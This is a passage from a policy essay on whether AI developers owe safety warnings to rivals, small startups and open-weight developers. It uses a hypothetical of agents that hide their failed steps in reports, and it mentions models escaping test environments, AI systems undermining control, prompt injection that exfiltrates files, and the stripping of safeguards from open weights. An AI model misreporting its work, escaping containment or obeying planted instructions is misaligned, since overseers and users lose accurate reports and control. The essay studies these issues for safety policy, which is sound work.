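The essay also cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. A senior researcher at Anthropic said staff were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

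These accounts, which date from 2023 to 2025, are mostly second-hand and concern research papers more than urgent warnings. The essay's author is confident that laboratories keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why. A laboratory might want to be the only one ready for stricter laws, or might hide a technique to avoid criticism for not paying to use it. Or its researchers may be busy and think a routine engineering fix doesn't deserve a paper.

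Innocent explanations for not publishing safety work fit the economic theory as well as suspicious ones do. A team that leaves a useful fix unpublished because the paper would take two weeks has considered its own time but not the benefit to other developers.

The self-driving car industry offers a clearer case of deliberate secrecy. The essay cites interviews with people in the industry, published by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as private and as a competitive advantage, which helps explain why companies were reluctant to share crash data.

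The essay also considers possible benefits of secrecy. Less careful companies would have to build their own safety teams, which might understand the methods better, and staffing those teams might leave fewer people to work on capabilities. That could be a reason not to hand over a complete research programme, but it is a poor reason to withhold a warning from a company about to release a faulty agent, because a new safety team would not be ready in time.

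### What Chinese and Western scientists have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first with Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The meeting's statement, printed in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), describes AI safety as a global public good that deserves public and private investment, "with advances in safety shared widely". It also calls for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

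The Chinese version of that statement is looser and describes AI safety as a *common interest* of the whole world. A year later, the Chinese text of the Venice statement used the economists' term for a public good.

The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), covers this subject more fully than the others in the series. It calls AI safety a global public good because the risks are global, and it asks states to cooperate on safety in academic and technical work, separately from their competition over capabilities. The signatories listed on the web page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI. Researchers from an American company and a Chinese competitor thus endorsed the same text, though a researcher's signature does not commit the company.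 Two years later, Anthropic staff published their criticism of the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

The Venice statement proposes that developers answer to authorities in their own countries, and that those authorities coordinate with one another on matters such as incident reporting and emergency plans. It does not include a request for companies to alert foreign competitors.

Two other meetings focused on red lines that AI systems must not cross. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the first set in Beijing in March 2024. Participants at the Shanghai meeting in July 2025 discussed evidence that some AI systems already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, then returned to the subject of red lines.

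The London meeting of April 2026 came closer to the question of warnings. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed its declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories assign the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They ask governments to work with industry on ways to share signs of AI-enabled cyber threats, and call arrangements between the leading AI jurisdictions essential. These signs are close to warnings, but governments would build the channels for sharing them.

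The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that Casper and Mindermann helped to write, also has contributors from American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. The Singapore Consensus says the leading AI powers and companies have an interest in agreeing on information sharing "for the global public good". It adds that sharing much of what researchers learn often benefits every party with little or no competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

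### From a public good to a duty

A fireworks display over a harbour is a public good because everyone within sight can watch it and one person's view takes nothing away from another's. Yet nobody has a duty to put one on. Economists use the label to predict that private parties will supply too little of something people value. Calling something a public good doesn't establish that it is important enough to require, or that any particular person must pay for it.

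The argument "AI safety is a global public good, so laboratories must share it" leaves out two steps: that sharing would prevent serious harm, and that the laboratory should bear the burden rather than a government or the endangered people themselves. For a simple warning, the case for rescuing people when it takes little sacrifice supplies both steps. The laboratory has already paid for the discovery, since it was studying its own agents anyway.

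Who should pay for research is harder to settle. It could be the companies that create the danger, those with the most money or, through taxes, everyone who benefits. The Ditchley statement calls for more spending by both leading developers and governments. The Venice statement proposes global research funds financed by states, philanthropists and companies. Each of these answers rests on a judgement about fairness that does not follow from the definition of a public good.

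Blomquist and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than specific policies, and they do not claim to have derived a duty. They also warn that the public-good framing could lead companies to invest less in safety research if they must give away every advance while paying for it themselves. The worry is reasonable for techniques, especially since best-shot goods already encourage free riding. It matters less for warnings, because a laboratory needs to find the faults in its own systems whether or not it tells anyone else.

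Blomquist and colleagues also worry about accountability. They write that people often and reasonably treat AI safety as the responsibility of the leading companies and states. Describing it as a task for all of humanity could let those companies and states avoid some of that responsibility. Climate negotiators faced a similar problem and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has obligations but not the same ones. Blomquist and colleagues suggest building on local and national rules first, as happened with nuclear and aviation safety, to keep it clear who must do what.

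The risk of dilution is greatest for jobs that many parties could do, such as funding research. A careless developer might also misuse the public-good framing to excuse neglecting its own tests, arguing that better-funded companies owe it their results.

A rule could settle who must supply which safety knowledge. In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), after several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had broken out of test environments. The signatories want an international body to set standards for containing AI models and keep a record of containment failures. Companies would have to report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public. That would turn one kind of safety knowledge into a true public good, though publication might come too late for a competitor with the same weakness.

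Self-interest may sometimes be enough to make developers share safety knowledge without a rule. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever others do. They apply it to great powers, but a leading laboratory could be in the same position. In the four-developer example, a careful company that gave its technique to the careless one would be protecting itself from a catastrophe, so its managers would have a reason to share even if they felt no obligation to foreigners. They would have no such reason to warn the Chinese company about agents that lose payroll files in Chengdu. The case for that warning depends entirely on what the laboratory owes the clerk.

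## Do small developers have a claim to be warned?

A payroll clerk whose employer bought an agent from the twelve-person startup is as exposed to the hidden-failure fault as the clerk in Chengdu, and has the same claim to protection. The startup should be the easiest of the three companies to warn, since it is American and hardly threatens the laboratory's business. Yet startups are unlikely to hear about such faults, because the leading AI companies set up their sharing arrangements mostly for one another.

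### Who hears about safety findings today

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws in AI models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards and designing evaluations. The Forum reports that the exchange has already led to concrete improvements at member companies. Outsiders can check little of this, because very few details of how the members share information are public (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

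The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, publish guidelines for managing them and have a review process that can delay or stop a release. It must also support the Forum financially for at least three years.

The capability condition is easier to meet than it sounds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026, would probably qualify. But a twelve-person company that adapts another developer's model would struggle to show that it operates "at scale", and it may not know whether it will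 still exist in three years.

The agreement covers weaknesses that compromise a model's intended functionality. That seems to include the hidden-failure fault, although the Forum's examples are all attacks by outsiders. But none of the three companies that use the faulty recipe belongs to the Forum, so the American laboratory could tell every member about the fault without reaching any of the three.

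Other arrangements include more countries but commit their members to less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu from China, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The companies agreed to "work toward information sharing", but the commitments don't specify what a company must tell its competitors, or when.

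Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national regulators. Those reports do not go to other developers. A fault that a laboratory catches before it hurts anyone would not normally count as a serious incident.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is mainly about what each company does internally. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump uses for AI in general. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. webindia123's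 *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They also agreed to meet regularly to draw up standards and best practices. That could lead them to share findings with one another, but it gives startups nothing. The accord is voluntary, and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start".

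The Open Secure AI Alliance, a much wider group, formed six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It had more than 120 member organisations by 4 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would let an organisation confidentially report an incident, a misbehaving agent or a near miss. The alliance would analyse the report, notify the parties affected and flag safety controls that keep failing across its membership.

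This is close to what the startup needs, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance. It therefore has fewer of the laboratories likely to discover a new fault than the Forum does, though it has more of the companies that would need to hear about one. Amazon and Microsoft take part in both, but the Forum's confidentiality rules presumably limit what they can pass on.

### The case for telling everyone affected

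A simple rule would be to warn every developer whose system might have the flaw. Developers copy one another's training methods, use overlapping text and often start from the same downloadable models, so anyone who finds a phrase that defeats one company's safeguards will probably try it on the others. If someone finds a flaw and tells only the company whose model they found it in, other developers' customers stay exposed.

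The rule also saves the finder from guessing which developers need the warning. In the hidden-failure case, the laboratory happens to know which companies use the recipe, but companies often keep their training methods secret. Each recipient knows how it trained its own agents, so it can quickly tell whether a warning might apply.

Felstead makes a similar case for sharing between frontier laboratories. He argues that sharing accounts of incidents and near misses stops companies from repeating one another's mistakes, and that sharing safety methods avoids duplicated work and raises minimum standards across the industry. Both benefits should be larger for a startup, which has fewer people to discover a mistake or invent a method. Felstead mentions smaller laboratories when discussing pooled computing power for safety work, which would let them run tests they could not otherwise afford.

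### What wide notice costs

If twenty laboratories each sent out fifty warnings a year, and deciding whether one applies took half an hour, each recipient would spend 500 hours a year on them, about a quarter of one employee's working time. A company with thousands of staff would barely notice this, but a ten-person startup would, and it might start deleting the warnings unread.

The Forum gives a similar reason for keeping its own agreement narrow, warning that open-ended mandates can burden participants with "low-value noise". It says they can also lead to too little sharing, because nobody is clearly responsible for receiving a particular kind of information. Laboratories and startups can partly fix both problems. A laboratory can begin each warning by saying who it applies to, such as "for companies that train agents on an AI reviewer's grades", so that most recipients can stop reading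 after one line. A startup can name one person to receive warnings.

Leaks are harder to deal with. Suppose that each company trusted with a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it before everyone has repaired their systems, independently of the others. With six recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁶ = 6%.

With 120 recipients, the chance of a leak is 70%. Adding three outsiders to the original six raises it to 9%, or to 19% if each newcomer is five times as likely to leak as an existing member. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a warning could stay secret if shared with a few well-chosen outsiders, though probably not if sent to an industry-wide mailing list.

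The harm from a leaked warning depends on whether the fault needs an attacker to do damage. A jailbreak does no damage until somebody uses it, so every extra person who learns of it adds some risk. The hidden-failure fault needs no attacker, because the agents leave out failed steps whether or not anyone knows they do. A dishonest supplier might use the knowledge to pass off bad work to its customers, but most people who read a leaked warning about this fault would be safer for it. The argument for telling everyone affected is therefore very strong for a fault like this, and weaker for a jailbreak that works on dozens of models, where a laboratory has good reason to choose its recipients.

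### Choosing who qualifies

A laboratory might consider at least four things: whether a developer is exposed to the hazard, how much harm its systems could do, whether it can act on the warning, and whether it can keep the warning confidential.

A ten-person startup, for example, might license a model from the French competitor and fine-tune it (train it further) for the narrower job of booking freight. The startup has never heard of the faulty recipe, but the French company used it, so the freight agent may have inherited the habit of hiding failures. Fine-tuning could have weakened the habit or left it intact, and the only way to find out is to test the agent.

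Exposure has to count, because a warning is useless to a developer whose system can't have the fault. Exposure has little to do with a company's size. Outsiders often can't see it, which weakens it as a criterion. The American laboratory might know that the French company uses the recipe but not know that the freight startup exists.

If the laboratory ranked developers by potential harm, a startup with forty customers would come near the bottom. That may justify warning the startup later, but it can't justify leaving it out, because a customer whose shipment is lost by an agent is no better off if the agent came from a small company. Headcount is also a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's system is. Ten people fine-tuning Zhipu's GLM-5.3, for example, are working with a model that can build complete cyberattacks.

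The freight startup can do more about a warning than its size suggests. Nobody there can retrain the French company's model, but on the day the warning arrives they could switch the agent off, compare its reports with the carriers' records or ask customers to check their bookings. The lack of a safety team is a poor reason for a laboratory not to warn the startup, because a company without one is less likely to find the fault itself. It probably needs the test and the fix as well as the warning.

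The startup is weakest on confidentiality. It may have no security staff and no track record for a laboratory to judge, and the threat of heavy damages for breaking a contract is a weak deterrent if it has no money to pay them. These are fair reasons to withhold a working jailbreak while larger companies repair their safeguards, but they don't justify withholding a two-sentence warning that would do little harm if it became public.

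So only two of the four considerations should determine whether a developer has a claim to a warning. It has one, on behalf of the people who use its systems, if it may have the fault and could do something about it. The laboratory should consider potential harm when deciding whom to contact first and how hard to try, and confidentiality when deciding how much detail to send and when.

In the hidden-failure case, the four companies compare as follows.

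| Company | Exposure | Possible harm | Ability to act | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting startup | Uses the recipe | Lost or wrong records at its customers | Can suspend the agent at once, may need help with a fix | Weak |
| Freight startup | May have inherited the fault | Missed shipments for a few dozen customers | Can suspend the agent but not retrain the model | Weak |
| French competitor | Uses the recipe | Many customers, and companies that build on its model | Can develop its own fix | Probably good |
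| Chinese company | Uses the recipe | Anyone who runs its published model | Can delay the release for the next six weeks | Hard for the laboratory to judge |

All four have a claim to the warning. If the laboratory had to choose an order, the accounting startup would have a good case for coming first, because its agent already handles real accounts. The Chinese company has six weeks before a release that nobody can reverse, but it needs most of that time to repair its agents.

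The laboratory should also offer the accounting startup the test and the fix. Neither would help an attacker much, and the startup may not be able to produce them itself. The French company could probably manage with the warning alone, though the fix would save it time.

The laboratory doesn't know about the freight startup, but the French company does, because the startup is its customer. If the laboratory asks each recipient to pass the warning on to anyone building on its models, it can reach small developers without finding them one by one. This works less well for models that people download anonymously.

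### Secrecy and exclusion

A group of large companies could also use confidentiality to keep smaller ones at a disadvantage. Customers prefer agents that fail less often, so a company that learns privately about a common fault can gain an advantage by fixing it before its competitors do. Members fund the Forum and their representatives oversee it, while the companies outside include their competitors. The arrangement could favour members even if they intended no harm to startups.

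The concern would grow if the same companies wrote the industry's rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to launch their own standards body by early 2027, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but the executive order that might have created one stalled inside the Trump administration. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, though its enforcement powers were still unclear. A startup could face tests based on failures that only the three companies had been able to study.

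There is little evidence that the Frontier Model Forum's members are trying to shut anyone out. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and to develop safety tools for the wider industry. But because frontier companies come first, the freight startup would still have a long wait.

The members also have a reasonable argument for privacy. The Forum says that information sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value when participants fear competitive harm or legal liability. Antitrust law, which restricts some cooperation between competitors, makes them more cautious. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that managers who would refuse to publish sensitive research might still approve sharing it with other laboratories, because bad publicity is less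 of a concern. The six members would probably write fewer frank messages if they expected each one to reach 120 organisations.

Small developers usually benefit from a large developer's work through publication. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. Amodei believes that competition for staff also helps spread good practice, because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. That pressure is probably weaker on a ten-person startup that rarely competes for the same people, but the startup can still learn from any safety work that is published.

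The Forum's members could keep attack methods and transcripts private and still send outsiders a short notice by a fixed date, after the companies most at risk had time to respond. They would lose little of the frankness they value in their private exchanges. If they kept a finding secret indefinitely when no attacker could use it, the most likely reason would be commercial advantage.

Reciprocity is a fair condition for access to detailed research, but not for a warning that protects a startup's customers. Members might still object that startups would receive warnings and contribute nothing, since the Forum describes sharing as a two-way exchange. But small developers may have more to contribute than that. The freight startup's staff watch one agent do the same job every day, so they could easily be the first to notice that its report omits a failed booking.

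## Do open-weight developers have the same claim?

The French company knows its customers and can pass a warning on to the freight startup, but the Chinese company will have no list of the businesses that download its model. Those businesses' customers need protection as much as anyone else's, so a developer that plans to publish its weights still has a claim to a warning on their behalf. But publication limits what anyone can do with the warning, so its value depends heavily on when it arrives.

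### What publication changes

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it, but existing copies would have kept working.

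Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can filter out dangerous requests and suspend customers who keep making them, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests, but further training can undo that, sometimes by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people who want an unsafe version don't need the skill to make one, because a single capable team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everybody. Staff of Zhipu wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so these are partly the views of a leading open-weight developer.

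Open-weight models are also harder to repair. When the developer of a closed model fixes it, every customer gets the new version. An open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. It doesn't know who most of its users are, and some will have built products on the old version and would have to retest them. Tse and colleagues add that many applications may depend on a few open models, so one unrepaired flaw can cause failures in all of them.

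### Before release and after it

A warning is therefore most useful before the weights are public. With six weeks left, a single decision by the Chinese company can protect everyone who would have downloaded the faulty version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the broader point that a developer's precautions before release matter more because release is irreversible.

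After release, the value of a warning depends on whether the harm requires an attacker. The hidden-failure fault can cause harm without one, so a late warning still helps any business that installs a corrected version or starts checking the agent's reports.

Other faults do need an attacker. Suppose that a sentence planted on a web page could make the company's agent send its owner's files to a stranger. If nobody publicises the fault, each business running the agent has a 5% chance of losing files this way over the next year. Publicity raises the chance to 20% for businesses that keep the old version, while those that install a corrected version are safe. If a fraction *u* of the businesses update, the average risk after publicity is

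(1 − *u*) × 20%.

Announcing a fault in an open-weight model can raise its users' average risk if too few of them install the fix. In an invented example, each business using the model has a 5% chance of being attacked through the fault if it isn't publicized. An announcement removes the risk for businesses that update but raises it to 20% for those that don't, so the average risk falls only if more than 75% update. If only half update, it doubles to 10%. A closed developer can update everyone, so its customers gain from the repair. The result changes if attackers are likely to discover the fault anyway. If the risk without publicity were 15%, the announcement would help if more than a quarter of the businesses updated.

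A corrected version does very little when the model's user is the attacker. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the copy whose safeguards fail, and more such people may learn from a public warning which copy to download. The warning still helps potential victims, who can strengthen their defences. Tse and colleagues accept that if a model proves unacceptably dangerous after release, the developer can no longer take it back, so the response has to come from the wider network of companies and institutions around the model.

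Some remedies must be applied long before release. A developer has to remove dangerous material from its training data before training begins, which may be months earlier. Six weeks might be enough to repeat the last stage of training with a better reward, and the developer could add a caution to the model's documentation on the final day. A laboratory that waits to warn a rival until the rival announces a release date may be too late to give the most useful advice.

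Releasing a model in stages leaves more time for a warning. According to Tse and colleagues, Zhipu first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model as an online service. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Anthropic's tests suggest the safeguards were still weak, but a competitor that found a serious fault during those stages could have told Zhipu before it published the weights.

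### Whom to tell once the weights are out

The original developer should usually hear about a fault first, and in private. It has the training data and code, so it is best placed to produce a corrected version, and it can avoid repeating the fault in its next model. But it can't contact most of the people who already have the faulty version.

A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can put a notice where everyone who downloads the model will see it. It can also stop offering a dangerous version, though it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Platforms don't always do this consistently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site carried more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but left up other models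 that advertised similar uses, and did not answer questions about why. Its policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, and a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that.

Companies that run the model can act on the day they are warned, as the freight startup could. These companies may be easier to find than their number suggests. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need substantial computing power, so a few cloud companies may run them for many smaller customers. Warning those cloud companies would quickly reach a large share of users.

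Makers of derivatives, who train the model further and publish the result, are harder to reach because nobody has a complete list of their versions. Casper and colleagues say that current methods would need millions of comparisons to work out which models on Hugging Face descend from which. Like the freight startup, these makers have to test their own versions for the fault. A maker who had removed the safeguards on purpose would have no use for a warning that they were weak, but might still welcome one about hidden failures.

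Developers of similar closed models may also need to be warned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to find vulnerabilities in closed models by studying open-weight ones, which avoids the monitoring they would face if they probed the closed models directly. A laboratory that finds a weakness in a competitor's open-weight model therefore has a selfish reason to help deal with it.

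### Which safety knowledge would help

Open-weight developers need safeguards that keep working when nobody controls the model. They get little use from many of the safeguards that closed laboratories rely on, such as monitoring customers.

One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several versions of a language model from scratch, some of them without text related to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), which is small by current standards. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set, and the strictest filter removed all of them. A milder filter used a second AI model to keep the harmless ones of those documents for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

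The filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions about the removed subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards that the researchers had added after training withstood less than a tenth as much.

These findings have important limits. The questions tested harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. The strongest combination of attacks defeated every safeguard tested. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. If so, filtering would do little for the Chinese company, whose agents learned an unwanted behavior from their rewards.

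Two studies from 2026 offer conflicting evidence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. Rathi works at Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, but any open-weight developer can read the paper and try the method.

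Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, give more reason for caution. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins while largely preserving their other abilities, and the effect grew with model size. But even for the largest models, about $80 of computing time restored what filtering had removed. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

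Both figures assume the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting it could be the main obstacle, since the harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering may therefore stop amateurs more effectively than a well-funded group with its own experts. It is still worth sharing, but a developer would be wrong to treat it as a guarantee.

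Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous somebody could make the model after its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They then compared their versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

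The altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, though it scored one point higher on a biology test. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. In simulated computer networks, none of the OpenAI models completed an attack without hints. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity.

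Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. They also warn against judging a release only by what it adds, because a series of models can reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last open one and looks acceptable. Their reassuring results are now out of date, since GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks, but other developers can still use the method. The researchers offered it as guidance for future releases, though they described the training only in outline and kept the altered models private.

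The study also produced some evidence against partial filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology-related text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters removed far more, but it shows why a developer needs to know the details of a technique.

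Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer, from filtering data in many languages to tracing a model's descendants. They also read the technical reports for popular 2025 models from ten organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only OpenAI's described testing a maliciously altered model. None discussed training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its copies. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may take precautions without reporting them, but the gaps suggest that many open-weight developers could benefit from a test like OpenAI's. Few could afford to repeat it in full, so a laboratory might help them more by running it for them than by sending instructions.

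### Would helping them reward recklessness?

An open-weight release can't be reversed, which can be a reason either to help the developer or to refuse. A developer about to release a model irreversibly has an especially urgent need to know what is wrong with it. But open-weight developers choose to release their models this way, and some people consider that choice reckless. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and Petropoulos write that without substantial progress on standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". A laboratory that agreed might not want to help with the release or make it look respectable.

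This is a poor reason to withhold a warning. A mechanic who disapproves of street racing should still tell a racer that his brakes are about to fail, because he could hit pedestrians. The warning doesn't help him race, and may persuade him not to. Warning the Chinese company that its agents hide their failures likewise gives it a reason to delay.

The objection is stronger against sharing safeguards, because having them could make a developer more likely to release a model. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of publishing a dangerous model, and a safeguard would reduce the expected harm from publication by a tenth. If having the safeguard raised the chance of publication to 70%, the expected harm would rise from 60% to 63% of what certain publication without the safeguard would cause. A safeguard that halved the harm would be worth sharing even if it made publication certain, because the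 expected harm would fall to 50%. Weak safeguards are therefore the most likely to backfire, and attackers can cheaply undo many of the existing ones.

A laboratory can also avoid appearing to endorse a release. It can say in its message that it thinks the company should keep the weights private, and it can refuse to let the company advertise the exchange as an endorsement. Casper and colleagues warn researchers to watch for "safety washing", which a company could easily do by vaguely announcing that the two companies "collaborate on safety".

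Open release is often not reckless. Independent researchers can examine the weights directly, check the developer's claims and repeat its experiments. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also praises open models for allowing wide testing and making the AI market less concentrated. Some of what outsiders learn will apply to closed models that use similar training methods, so closed laboratories benefit too.

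Tse and colleagues add that open models let people adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect, and let hospitals and other organisations keep sensitive data on their own computers. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, in its response to the attack by agents from OpenAI, a closed developer (Udinmwen, 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*).

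Tse and colleagues admit that these benefits don't justify every release. They advise developers to publish the weights when the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously alters the model, restrict or stage access when the risk is higher, and suspend the release when a model crosses a red line. A laboratory could use a similar scale to decide how much help to give an open-weight developer. If the model is low-risk, the laboratory has little reason to withhold a safeguard it would share with a closed competitor. If it believes the model is too dangerous to publish, it should explain the danger and offer help keeping the weights private, but it need not help prepare the release.

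A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that companies should have to reduce their models' foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. On that view, an open-weight developer that receives a warning has to act on it, just as a closed developer would, and can't excuse a faulty release by pointing to the benefits of openness.

### How far is open-source software a guide?

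Programmers have long told one another about flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, copy and change. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them an agreed period to fix it, often about 90 days, and then publishes the details. The practice suits flaws that maintainers can fix and whose fixes users have good reason to install. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three such flaws in Diffusers, an open-source library for AI models. They allowed a malicious set of model files to run its own code on any computer that loaded it.

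Developers can't recall open weights once they have released them. Nobody can recall old copies of software either, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, but programmers still report flaws to the maintainers. The inability to recall open weights is therefore a poor reason to withhold a warning, though it is a reason to plan the timing carefully.

Open-weight models are harder to repair than open-source software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, and people who maintain modified copies can usually add the same lines. No one can edit a model's billions of weights so precisely. The developer normally has to train the model further, which may introduce new faults, and makers of derivatives may have to redo their own training on the corrected version. Outsiders can't easily fix the model themselves, because most open-weight developers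 don't publish their training data and methods.

Software users tend to want a fix because the flaw exposes them to attack, but someone using a model to cause harm wants the unfixed version. Coordinated disclosure does not solve this problem, because it relies on users to protect themselves once a fix is available.

The usual 90 days of silence would not suit an unreleased model. If the American laboratory told the Chinese company about the fault today and agreed to those terms, the silence would last almost seven weeks beyond the release. Businesses would be installing the agent while both companies knew that it hid its failures. A better agreement would end the silence on the release date unless the company had fixed the fault or postponed the release.

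People who find flaws may need legal protection too. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to leave good-faith safety researchers alone, and that some create legal or technical obstacles for them. A developer that wants to hear about flaws in its models could start by making that promise and publishing an address for reports.

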